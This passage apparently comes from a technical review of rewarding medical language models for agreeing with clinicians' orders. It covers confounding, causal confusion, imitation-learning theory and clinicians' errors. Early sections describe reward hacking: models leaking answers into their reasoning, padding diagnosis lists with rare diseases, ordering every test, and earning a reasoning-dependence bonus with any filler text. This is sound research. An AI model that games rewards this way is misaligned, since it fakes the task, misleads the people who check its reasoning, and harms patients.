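reward = correctness − 0.5 × penalty for revealing the answer − 0.3 × penalty for misplaced text

The first penalty applies when the reasoning section closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The second applies when too many words come before it. The table shows how often two 3-billion-parameter models broke these rules after training with and without the penalties.

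| Model | Questions | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Medical licensing | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 | Broader health topics | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical licensing | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Broader health topics | 45% | 20% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen2.5, but the results for Llama 3.2 are mixed, and its accuracy on the broader questions dropped from 20% to 15%. Each test used only 200 questions. The researchers also counted violations with essentially the same rules as for the penalties, so they would have missed cases where a model gave away the answer in unusual wording.

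Skipped reasoning matters more for premise 5 than misplaced reasoning, which a reader can still find. If a model ends each step with an order code and the reward depends only on that code, the model can earn the full reward without discussing the patient's findings. Tarek and Beheshti's penalties would at most require it to write something that looks less like an answer.

Models can also game rewards based on a list of answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every list of diagnoses in the hope of a match, or gave diagnoses vague enough to fit many diseases. The paper's remedy was to check each diagnosis against closely related wrong ones from the same case and give no reward to any that matched most of them, since those were too vague. With orders, the equivalent trick would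 be to request every common test, which would increase any reward that gives credit for matches without penalizing extras.

### Rewarding a model for relying on its reasoning

If the trouble is that written reasoning need not affect the answer, a developer could reward a model when it does. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this outside medicine. Their model, Qwen3-8B, read synthetic group conversations and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was right about 13% of the time. The reward was

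r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

where "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. "Dependence" is 1 if cutting the model's reasoning short changes its decision, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision that depended on the full reasoning therefore earned 1.3 points instead of 1.

The bonus made no measurable difference to faithfulness, even on the quantity it targeted, and it did not clearly improve the decisions. On macro-F1, which gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, the untrained model scored 0.536, the model trained on accuracy alone scored 0.520, and the model trained with the bonus added scored 0.549. Scores differed more between repeated runs with the same reward than between the two rewards.

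Mendi and Bent trace the failure to how they measured dependence. Without its reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at almost every opportunity, including 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting the reasoning short made it more likely to speak, whatever the missing text had contained. Replacing the removed reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more decisions. A model could thus earn the bonus if its decisions depended on having some text in the reasoning section, whether or not that text made sense.

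Their better-controlled comparison is more encouraging about the untrained model. When the first half of its real reasoning was kept, its decisions were closer to the ones it made with full reasoning than when filler was used. The effect was modest but statistically reliable. The researchers also tried to predict the model's decision from its internal activity. Before the reasoning began, this worked barely better than predicting the decision from the conversation text (AUROC 0.664 against 0.631). After the reasoning, it worked almost perfectly (0.976). The decision therefore seems to have formed while the model was writing its reasoning, and the reasoning seems to have contributed to it.

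Training with the bonus also increased how often the model's stated reason for speaking matched the true one, from 37.8% before training to 47.4% after. Mendi and Bent warn against treating this as a gain in faithfulness, since a model can learn to name the right reason without using it.

The measurement problem probably carries over to medicine, because it comes from how the model behaves when its reasoning is missing, and a clinical model could have its own default, such as ordering a blood count for everyone. The decisions are also similar, since doctors often have to decide whether to act at all, and any particular test is the wrong choice for most patients at most moments. The effect sizes are less likely to carry over, because the conversations were artificial, each decision had only two options, and a larger model working through a difficult case may depend more on its written reasoning.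 Nobody has yet tested a reward that uses the filler comparison, so the result is evidence against this particular bonus, but a better one might still work.

Some clinical systems, by design, don't produce faithful rationales. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), the system first selects a treatment, and a language model then writes a rationale for it. The rationale may be medically sound and useful to a doctor, but it can't be the reason the system chose the treatment.

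### Learning from reasons that clinicians wrote down

A more direct way to teach reasons is to train on them. Rashidi (2026), in *Teaching LLMs How ICU Physicians Approach Clinical Reasoning Through OMOP-Aligned Retrieval*, describes ICU-REACT, a dataset developed with 19 clinicians to train models to find the relevant information in an intensive-care record and reason from it. After fine-tuning on it, models from three families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, consistently outperformed their original versions on five clinical reasoning benchmarks. They also beat other open-source models, both general and medical.

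The gains extended beyond the original tasks to diagnosis, treatment and *script concordance tests*. In a script concordance test, the test-taker reads a short case with a possible diagnosis or plan, then judges how much a new finding strengthens or weakens it. The gain on these tests is the most relevant because they are close to the first test of clinical logic. However, the scoring compares answers with those of a panel of experts, who can share a mistake.

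These results suggest that training on written reasons may help, but they don't show that the reasons caused the improvement. Extra training on intensive-care cases might have helped even if the examples had contained only answers. Rashidi calls for prospective evaluation before anyone uses the models in patient care.

*MERLIN-DDx* (2026) makes the comparison that would settle this point, but a language model wrote the reasons. Its dataset covers 10,400 hospital admissions, and the method checks the conclusion of each reasoning step against a medical reference work and the patient's record. Models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to assign diagnosis codes either from these reasoning traces or from the same cases with only the codes. At every size, the models trained on the traces did better on a measure that counts rare diagnoses as heavily as common ones.

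*EarlyDx* (2026) suggests the opposite for small models. A 2-billion-parameter model's F1 score was 0.046 lower when it was trained to write a rationale before its diagnoses than when it was trained to give the diagnoses directly. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 0.008. Both studies are consistent with the idea that reasons are harder to learn than answers but worth learning if the model is large enough or the reasons are good enough.

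Published case reports are a larger source of clinicians' own reasons. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) contains 14,489 diagnostic cases from such reports, with the clinicians' reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 reached a diagnostic accuracy of 48% and mentioned 64% of the clinicians' reasons. Fine-tuning other models on these cases raised their accuracy by an average of 29% and their coverage of the clinicians' reasons by 41%, relative to their starting scores. But doctors usually write case reports once they know the diagnosis, so the reasoning in them is likely to be tidier than the reasoning at the bedside. They also tend to choose unusual patients.

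Training can also reward good reasons instead of imitating them. *FaithMed* (2026) scored reasoning with rubrics initially developed with clinicians, and found that scoring individual steps worked better than scoring the whole answer at once. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025), which covers choosing medical scans, rewarding the quality of the reasoning improved both the reasoning and the accuracy of the answers. These results suggest that what premise 5 requires is achievable, but by a different route, since both projects rewarded the reasons themselves.

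### Are stated reasons more reliable than orders?

An order at least shows what the doctor decided to do. A written reason may be incomplete, or composed afterwards to justify a decision or protect against a lawsuit. *MERLIN-DDx* starts from the observation that clinical notes record conclusions rather than the reasoning behind them. Emergency notes may be better than most. According to *ER-REASON*, a dataset of emergency visits, they often explain which dangerous conditions the doctor considered and ruled out, because the next team needs to know, but the pace of the work still leaves much of the reasoning undocumented. Notes may also be inaccurate. When Berdahl and colleagues compared notes with observed behaviour, many of the recorded examinations had no support from the observers.

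Better documentation would not fully capture the reasons for clinicians' decisions, because some of their knowledge is tacit. A doctor who recognises, without knowing how, that a patient is dangerously ill may write "looks unwell" or cite a raised heart rate that played little part in the decision. A model trained on the heart-rate explanation would learn to give heart rate too much weight. A model trained only on the doctor's orders would avoid this error, but it would have to infer what prompted them from the rest of the chart.

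Even imperfect reasons can rule out some bad explanations. In the chest-pain hospital, a single note reading "chest pain, rule out heart attack" would distinguish the two models, which thousands of matching orders could not do. Reasons can also cover actions that doctors decided against, which don't appear in a list of orders. *RealICU* (2026), a benchmark for intensive care, requires models to name actions that could harm the patient as well as those likely to help, and to support each with evidence from the record. Senior intensive-care physicians annotated the benchmark.

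Clinicians could also reveal some of their logic without explaining it. A researcher could show them pairs of charts that differ in one detail, such as the white-cell count or the hour of arrival, and ask what they would order for each. Two hundred cases, each shown in its original form, with one relevant edit, and with one irrelevant edit, would require 600 decisions from each clinician. That is too few to train a model but enough to test whether its orders change when the clinicians' orders do. The method would capture some tacit knowledge because the clinicians only have to choose, but it would miss anything they could notice only at the bedside.

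## How confounding enters the demonstrations

Doctors treat patients with identical records differently because of information missing from the record, such as how ill a patient looks. They also respond to recorded factors that don't affect whether an action helps, such as the time of day or the patient's insurer.

Either way, the result is a non-causal practice pattern, because what clinicians do for patients with a given record no longer reflects what the action does for those patients. But hidden information and irrelevant cues cause different kinds of damage. Let s stand for the recorded findings, h for the hidden information and w for a recorded cue that makes no difference to the benefit. The doctor's policy is π(a | s, h, w), while the benefit of the action depends only on s and h. A model trained on the record can learn only the average over everything the doctor might have seen:

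π(a | s, w) = Σ_h P(h | s, w) · π(a | s, h, w)

If doctors used h well, averaging discards the reason their choices were sound. The model learns to follow w if the doctors did.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber collect examples of such cues in *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018). Payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression diagnoses, and the billing code for a visit may reflect reimbursement rules more than the reason the patient came. Other cues are harder to classify. Cancer patients who live far from a treatment centre are more likely to have surgery than chemotherapy. Distance does not affect the tumour, but chemotherapy usually requires many journeys, so a patient may sensibly prefer one operation.

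### One thousand patients with the same record

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but clinicians at the bedside can see that 400 are severely ill and 600 are mildly ill. Treatment cuts the risk of death from 40% to 25% in the severely ill, but its side effects raise the risk from 2% to 4% in the mildly ill. Clinicians treat 90% of the severely ill patients and 10% of the mildly ill ones. The table compares the clinicians' results with those of three policies that cannot distinguish the two groups.

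| Who gets the treatment | Deaths among 400 severe | Deaths among 600 mild | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients clinicians choose | 106 | 13 | 119 |
| A random 42% | 135 | 17 | 152 |
| Nobody | 160 | 12 | 172 |
| Everybody | 100 | 24 | 124 |

The clinicians treat 360 severe patients, of whom 90 die, and leave 40 untreated, of whom 16 die. They treat 60 mild patients and leave 540 alone, and about 13 of those 600 die. (Their lapses in both groups are ordinary clinical errors, which are a separate problem.)

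The record shows only that clinicians treated 420 of 1,000 such patients, or 42%. A model that reproduces this rate exactly cannot tell which patients to treat, so it treats 168 severe patients where the clinicians treated 360, and 252 mild patients where they treated 60. It gives the same number of treatments as the clinicians, but 33 more patients die.

A strong reward for agreement does even worse, because it pushes the model towards the more common action, which here is no treatment. As a result, 40% of the severe patients and 2% of the mild ones die, 172 in all.

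Compared with treating nobody, treating everybody saves 60 severe patients and kills 12 mild ones. The resulting 124 deaths are the fewest that any policy based on this record alone can achieve, even though the clinicians withheld treatment in most of the demonstrations. Treating everybody still does slightly worse than the clinicians, who spared most of the mild patients the side effects.

The raw death rates are misleading. About 92 of the 420 treated patients die (22%), compared with 27 of the 580 untreated ones (4.6%), so the drug appears to multiply the risk of death by almost five. In a randomized trial, treated patients would die less often than untreated ones (12.4% compared with 17.2%). The raw rates differ from the trial's because the condition that prompts the treatment also makes the patient more likely to die, which epidemiologists call *confounding by indication*.

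Copying a better clinician would not help. Suppose the best doctor treats every severe patient and no mild ones, and 112 patients die. This doctor treats 40% of patients, but if a model copies that rate by treating a random 40%, 153 die. If a doctor treats everybody, 124 die, and the same number die under a model that copies this doctor. Selecting doctors by results would therefore pick the one whose copy does worse. Subtracting clinicians' general policy from the best doctor's, as a baseline, would not fix the reward either. The best doctor treats 40% of patients and clinicians in general treat 42%, so the difference favours withholding treatment.

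This example exposes a gap in the proposal's mathematical argument that copying the best doctor's whole policy would give patients that doctor's results. Even if the hospital assigned patients to doctors at random and the doctors affected patients only through recorded actions, as the argument requires, the copy would lose 41 more patients than the doctor. The argument works only if the copy also receives the information that the doctor used.

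Better notes can supply some of the missing information. Suppose clinicians write that some of the severe patients look very ill, whether or not they got the treatment, and never write this about a mild patient.

| Severe patients the notes identify | Deaths if the model matches clinicians' frequencies | Deaths if it always takes the commoner action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 172 |
| Half | 140 | 142 |
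| All | 119 | 112 |

When severity is fully recorded, always taking the more common action changes from the most harmful approach to the best one, because it removes the clinicians' lapses. Whether agreement with clinicians makes a good reward therefore depends heavily on how much of what the doctor saw was recorded. *Learning Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (Arno and Demeester, 2025) studies policies that use clinical text as well as tables and aim to prioritise the patients who would benefit most. Text helps with confounding only if the doctor wrote down the relevant details.

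### Signs of hidden information in real records

The 1,000 patients are invented, but real records contain many signs that doctors act on more than the recorded results. Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals and tried to predict three-year survival from one type of laboratory test at a time. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of 272 types of test. For 211 of those, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22 included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups. For 118 of the 174 tests in a further comparison, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

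The white-cell count shows how this happens. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The time since the previous test was even more informative. Survival was 78.9% for a normal count taken less than a day after the last one, and 95.3% for a high count taken after at least a year.

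Each of these models used one type of test and three facts about the patient, so the study doesn't show how much timing would add for someone with the whole chart. Early-morning tests are more common among inpatients, so the clinical setting explained part of the effect of the hour, but not all of it.

The time of a test may be the only sign in the record that a doctor was worried, but it is a poor reason for treating anyone. A developer training a reward model can delete the timestamps and lose that sign, or keep them and risk ending up with a model that bases treatment on when tests were done.

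Sick patients also supply more of the demonstrations. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 people who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of a standard scale of physical health had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthiest patients, in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists the same imbalance among the biases in its data, along with tests ordered because doctors suspected a problem. A model that gives every recorded order equal weight therefore learns disproportionately from sick patients. When the record doesn't show how ill a patient is, the model may propose for someone mildly ill what doctors do for someone severely ill.

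### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The best-known medical example of this kind of confounding comes from a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the model's rule would have been more likely to send these patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

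The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because they could not inspect it for other rules of the same kind. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on data from 14,199 patients, and it learned the asthma rule again. It also associated a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease with lower risk, which they suspect is due to earlier or more aggressive care too. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

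Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the pneumonia model is suitable for a health insurer but needs repair before it is used to guide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and the asthma rule is correct for that purpose.

A reward for imitating doctors would probably have handled asthma well. The diagnosis was in the record and doctors responded to it with intensive care, so a model rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do the same. The danger arose because the actual model predicted outcomes and the hospitals planned to base decisions on its predictions. Learning from actions has an advantage here, but loses it when the chart omits the finding that prompted the action.

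### Causal confusion

Imitation can also fail when the record contains everything the doctor used along with other information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive by copying a person. One version's input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Another version's input shows only the road. Both predict the driver's braking well in the recordings. On a real road, the version with the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after someone brakes.

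De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in simulated control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the model's input. Models with this input still predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new recordings. But when they acted for themselves, they needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as models without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the added input made the model play worse even though it improved the predictions. An earlier driving experiment that the researchers cite found the same problem when a model was given the car's recent path. That model predicted human driving better than one without the history, but it drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

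Hospital records can contain signs of decisions that doctors have already made. A doctor who has decided on a CT scan with contrast dye may first order a kidney test, because the dye can be risky for people with poor kidney function. A model can then predict the scan from the kidney test without learning who needs a scan. When no doctor has yet made any decisions about a new patient, the model may fail to propose a necessary scan. It may also propose a scan for someone who had the kidney test for another reason.

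The LCBM in the original experiment is especially vulnerable to confounding because past actions were its only input. Testing it on new visits would not reveal the problem, because doctors made the decisions in those visits too. Using a learned reward instead of direct imitation does not reliably fix the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward models trained on human preferences relied on the wrong features, even with large numbers of comparisons.

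De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They first train a network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it learns a policy for every possible guess about which inputs matter. There are 2ⁿ guesses for n inputs, or over a billion for 30. They then choose among the guesses, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most or by running the policies and seeing which scores best.

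A hospital can't try competing policies on patients to see which do harm. It could instead ask clinicians about selected charts, and the method needs far fewer answers than the standard technique of repeatedly consulting an expert. Their answers might show that the kidney test is not a reason for the scan, but not what the original doctor saw at the bedside.

Causal confusion remains a problem in current systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, mentions driving models that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and others that repeat their last action. Most cases have needed their own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another case. Consulting the expert while the model is running is a more general solution, but it is expensive.

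### When a model treats its own orders as evidence

Another problem begins only when the model starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's choices, but doesn't know where the prize is, finds that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it can only pick at random, so its chance of a prize is one half, but after choosing it predicts a prize with certainty.

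If a clinician treats one of the 1,000 patients, the probability that the patient is severe rises from 40% to 86%, because 360 of the 420 treated patients are severe. If the clinician withholds treatment, it falls to 7%. A model's random choice to treat gives no information about severity, so the model's estimate should stay at 40%. If the model updates as though a clinician had ordered the treatment, its estimate will rise to 86%, and it may go on to propose intensive care for a mild patient. If it makes the same mistake after withholding treatment at random, its estimate will fall to 7%, and it may propose sending a severe patient home.

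The correction is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a). With h for the hidden information and o for what the model observes afterwards, the two calculations are

after a clinician's action: P(h | a, o) ∝ P(h) · P(a | h) · P(o | h, a)

after the model's own action: P(h | do(a), o) ∝ P(h) · P(o | h, a)

The factor P(a | h) drops out because the model chose its action without access to h. The model can still learn from the effects of its action, but not from having chosen it. Ortega and colleagues tried both calculations on a game with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. Without the correction, the model settled mostly on an inferior machine in two of three runs. With the correction, it moved towards the best machine in all three.

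A process reward could train this error into a reasoning model. Suppose the model proposes treatment as its first step, and an LCBM scores the next step. The LCBM was trained only on treatments that clinicians chose, so after any treatment it predicts the kind of care that severe patients receive. The reasoning model would get a higher reward for escalating care, even if its first step was a guess. Developers could avoid this by scoring each step against the doctor's recorded history, but then the model would not be trained to continue from its own decisions.

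In Ortega and colleagues' training method, an expert who knows the hidden information says what they would do in each situation the model reaches. The researchers described learning the same thing from a fixed set of demonstrations as an open problem that extra data alone cannot solve. The error matters less when later observations reveal what was hidden. If a blood pressure reading ten minutes later shows that the patient is stable, the model can correct itself before doing much harm.

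### When a copy can match the expert

An imitator can sometimes match an expert's results without seeing everything the expert sees. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when this is possible. In their example, an imitator learns to drive from drone footage that shows each car's speed and position but not the tail light of the car in front, which drivers respond to. In a numerical version, the human driver always scores 1, while a perfect copy of the driver's recorded behaviour averages 0.5.

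Their condition uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Delete the arrows that leave the action A, so that A no longer affects the outcome Y. The copy is guaranteed to match the expert's results if and only if some set Z of its available inputs satisfies

Y ⊥ A | Z in the remaining diagram

This means that among cases with the same Z, nothing else connects the expert's choice with the outcome. The copy should then choose each action as often as the expert does in cases with that Z.

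No such set exists for the 1,000 patients, because severity affects both treatment and death and isn't recorded. But suppose the doctors had instead treated 42% of patients according to their insurer, and the insurer had no connection with severity or survival. The condition would then hold even if the insurer weren't recorded. The doctors would lose 152 patients, and so would a copy that treated a random 42%. The irrelevant cue therefore wouldn't make the copy worse than the doctors, but both would lose more patients than the 124 who would die if everybody were treated.

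Giving an imitator more inputs can make it worse. In a simulation based on highway recordings, Zhang and colleagues' imitator matched the driver's results almost exactly when it used only the speed of the car in front, but much less closely when it also used the braking of a car to the left. That braking depended on both the hidden tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the outcome, so including the braking created a misleading link between the driver's action and the outcome. A chart entry that reflects both the doctor's private reasons and the patient's unrecorded frailty could mislead a clinical model in the same way, so giving the model every field in the chart is not automatically safe.

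When the condition fails, imitation may still be possible if the data include a measure through which the action and the hidden information have their entire effect on the outcome. The goal is then to reproduce the expert's results on that measure. Medical records rarely contain such a measure. Blood pressure, for example, captures only part of what makes an infected patient likely to die.

The analysis also requires a researcher to draw the diagram, deciding for each of the LCBM's roughly 900 actions which unrecorded facts influence both the action and the outcome. Records alone can't confirm these decisions. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) extends the theory to influences that operate only in some circumstances. This could help if severity affected the outcome for only some patients, but using the extension requires even more knowledge of how the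 hospital works.

### What instruments can remove

An instrument is a source of near-random variation that researchers can use to get round confounding. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use one to separate what an expert intended from disturbances in the recorded action. They assume

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + ε_t

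where u_t is information that only the expert has and ε_t is noise that neither the expert nor the model sees. In intensive care, a_t might be the amount of a drug that a patient receives through a pump, and ε_t an undetected pump fault. The fault changes both the dose and the patient's later blood pressure, so a simple copy would learn a false connection between the two.

If the disturbance fades within k steps, the history up to k steps ago is unrelated to the present disturbance, but it still helps to predict the patient's present state. That older history can therefore serve as an instrument. Writing h_t here for the recorded history up to time t, the method looks for a policy π that satisfies

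E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_t−k] = 0

In other words, the policy's errors must average zero whatever the older history was. The method outperformed earlier ones in simulated control tasks.

Hospital data may not meet the method's requirements. The researcher needs to know k, or an upper limit for it, and the instrument becomes weaker as k grows. Crowding in an emergency department can last for a patient's whole visit, which leaves no earlier history to use. The noise must also be additive in the action, which makes sense for a dose but not for a choice between CT and ultrasound.

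Even when the assumptions hold, the method learns the expert's average choice given the history, not what the expert saw. The 1,000 patients have identical histories, so it would still treat 42% of them, and 152 would die. It would do better if the patients' earlier records differed in ways that hinted at severity, such as a repeated white-cell count. The proposal's instrument, the near-random assignment of patients to doctors, can help show which doctors get better results, but it doesn't add what they saw to the record either.

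In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) allow for hidden influences that affect actions over several steps. They provide a test for finding a valid instrument, then learn the policy either with a simulator or from existing data alone. A hospital could use the test only if its records contained a suitable instrument. The simulator version would also need simulated patients who respond realistically to treatment.

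*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that several earlier approaches to hidden confounding assume the learner can ask the expert for more demonstrations. A hospital could arrange this for new patients by asking doctors at the bedside what they would do next, but it can't for the archived visits on which the proposal relies.

A simpler safeguard is for the model to leave the decision to the clinician when doctors have treated apparently identical patients differently. For the 1,000 patients, this would bring deaths back down to 119. But doctors also make different choices when either option is fine, so a model that deferred whenever their choices differed would often be no help.

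### Copying a treatment decision or choosing one

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, distinguishes the problem of imitating clinicians from the problem of helping a patient. For a patient with characteristics X and a treatment T, the best policy is

π* = argmax_π E_π[U(T, X)]

where U is the patient's utility, meaning how good the results are for that patient, including side effects. The average is over what would happen if doctors actually used the policy. Imitation instead looks for

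π̂ = argmin_π KL(π, π_0)

where π_0 is the policy of the clinicians whose decisions are in the data. Utility does not appear in this formula. Weisenthal's example is a community where doctors prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, on the basis of cholesterol levels alone. A perfect copy would do the same, whether or not the patients went on to have heart attacks. Training a language model to write the treatment plans found in medical notes has the same limitation, and its fluent medical vocabulary may make the limitation harder to notice.

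The two aims can be combined by maximising

E_π[U(T, X)] − λ · d(π, π̂)

where d measures the distance from usual practice and λ sets how much that distance matters. The objective for the log-probability reward has a similar form, but with agreement with the chosen experts in place of the patient's utility. Its penalty also favours resemblance, in this case to the reference model. Patients' outcomes enter only through the choice of which clinicians to copy.

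Maximising utility directly would not solve the problem of hidden information, because an unrecorded confounder would also distort the estimated effects of treatment. Patients also differ in how much they mind side effects, as Weisenthal notes, and their records may not mention this. Decisions based on raw death rates would leave all 1,000 patients untreated, and 172 would die, 20 more than if the clinicians' 42% treatment rate were copied. A randomised trial would correctly show that treating everyone is better than treating no one, but 124 would still die if everyone were treated, five more than under clinicians who could see which cases were severe.

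## Low-quality care in the demonstrations and how its errors spread

Clinicians make some choices that are wrong even given what they know, and rewarding a model for agreeing with them teaches it those choices too. An error here is an action with a worse expected result for the patient than another available action, judged by what the clinician knew at the time. This excludes sound decisions that look arbitrary only because the record omits information the clinician had.

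The most convincing studies of such errors look for patterns that hidden information can't explain.

### A birthday and a missed heart attack

A patient's fitness for surgery hardly changes in the few weeks around an 80th birthday. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) compared patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack in the two weeks before that birthday with those admitted in the two weeks after. All were admitted between 2006 and 2012 and had Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Surgeons performed a bypass on 7.0% of the 4,426 patients admitted before the birthday and 5.3% of the 5,036 admitted after.

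The two groups were otherwise similar, and guidelines don't recommend fewer bypasses from age 80. There was no similar drop around the 77th to 79th or the 81st to 83rd birthdays. Olenski and colleagues attribute the drop to left-digit bias, which makes a patient "in their 80s" seem frailer than one "in their 70s", just as it makes $4.99 seem much cheaper than $5.00.

After adjustment for patients' characteristics, 17.7% of the younger group and 19.8% of the older group died within 30 days. Even if each of the missing operations would have saved a life, they would account for only 1.7 points of this 2.1-point difference. The rest may be chance (the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 3.7 points), or doctors may also have become more cautious with other treatments.

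A behavioural model given patients' exact ages could learn this drop. The log-probability reward for proposing a bypass would then fall from −2.66 to −2.94 around the patient's birthday. Clinicians' wrong responses to race or sex would enter the reward the same way. Deleting those fields would only partly help, because a model can often infer them from the rest of the chart.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied tests for heart attack. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where the doctor's decision about testing did not fit the prediction. They then used patients' outcomes to check whether the doctor had acted on information the model lacked, and often the doctor had not. Doctors tested patients at predictably low risk, who gained nothing from it, and failed to test others at predictably high risk, who went on to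 suffer serious complications or die. Doctors on some shifts tested more readily than those on others, and this natural experiment confirmed both findings.

Financial incentives can't easily explain both overtesting and undertesting, since a hospital that profits from tests has no reason to skip them for the patients who need them most. The study found signs that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A reward that made a reasoning model order more tests for all patients would correct the undertesting but worsen the overtesting.

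### When pooling clinicians removes errors

An LCBM learns from many clinicians, so it need not repeat every individual's mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can outperform every expert whose work it learned from. Their first result is negative. If k experts contribute equally and the model reproduces their mixture of choices exactly, its expected score R is just their average:

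R(model) = (1/k) · Σ R(expert i) ≤ R(best expert)

The model can beat the best expert only if it favours the most common choices. One way to do this is to lower its sampling *temperature*, which concentrates its output on the most probable options. Near zero, this amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training transformers on games between human players rated no higher than a set cap. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500 at very low temperature. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. The researchers suspect that better players' mistakes are less varied, so a vote removes fewer of them. In common positions, the variety of moves did shrink as the cap rose.

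Training with a strong reward for agreement affects a model much like lowering the temperature. Suppose every decision has one right action and one wrong one. In 80% of cases, 70% of clinicians choose correctly. In the other 20%, most clinicians share a misconception and only 30% choose correctly. The average clinician is then right 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time. The table uses the earlier formula for the log-probability reward, with a reference model that gives both actions equal probability.

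| β | Right on the first 80% of cases | Right on the other 20% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 71% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 80% |

A strong reward raises overall accuracy from 62% to 80%, but the share of patients in the second group who get the right treatment falls from three in ten to almost none.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful the mistakes in each group are. If a mistake in the second group does k times as much harm as one in the first, the average clinician's harm is 0.24 + 0.14k and the model's is 0.20k, so the model does more harm once k exceeds 4. Heart attacks without chest pain could plausibly belong in the second group, since doctors who rely too heavily on chest pain tend to miss them, and missing one can be fatal.

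The model gives the same wrong answer when asked twice, so patients also lose the protection of a second opinion. In the second group, a patient who sees two clinicians with independent opinions has a 51% chance that at least one of them is right.

The error could then spread back into the records. If half of all clinicians started following the model, clinicians in the next set of demonstrations would take the right action in only 15% of the second group, down from 30%, and in 85% of the first group, up from 70%. A developer who retrained on these records would see greater agreement among clinicians and might mistake it for better evidence.

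### Independent mistakes and specialists

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed up the chess study with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. So pooling can work even when every expert is usually wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may not help.

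Some clinical errors are probably scattered. One doctor misreads a dose, another forgets a test, and correct decisions in their colleagues' records outnumber both mistakes. Errors caused by workload are partly scattered too, since they vary by the hour, but the extra admissions that Handel and colleagues found in busy periods are all errors in the same direction. Left-digit bias is shared across doctors, because they all use decimal numbers.

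Specialisation offers another way for a model to outperform its experts. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that it requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

where r is how well each expert handles case x, and g is the probability that a record of case x comes from that expert. In other words, the expert who handles a type of case better must also supply more of the examples.

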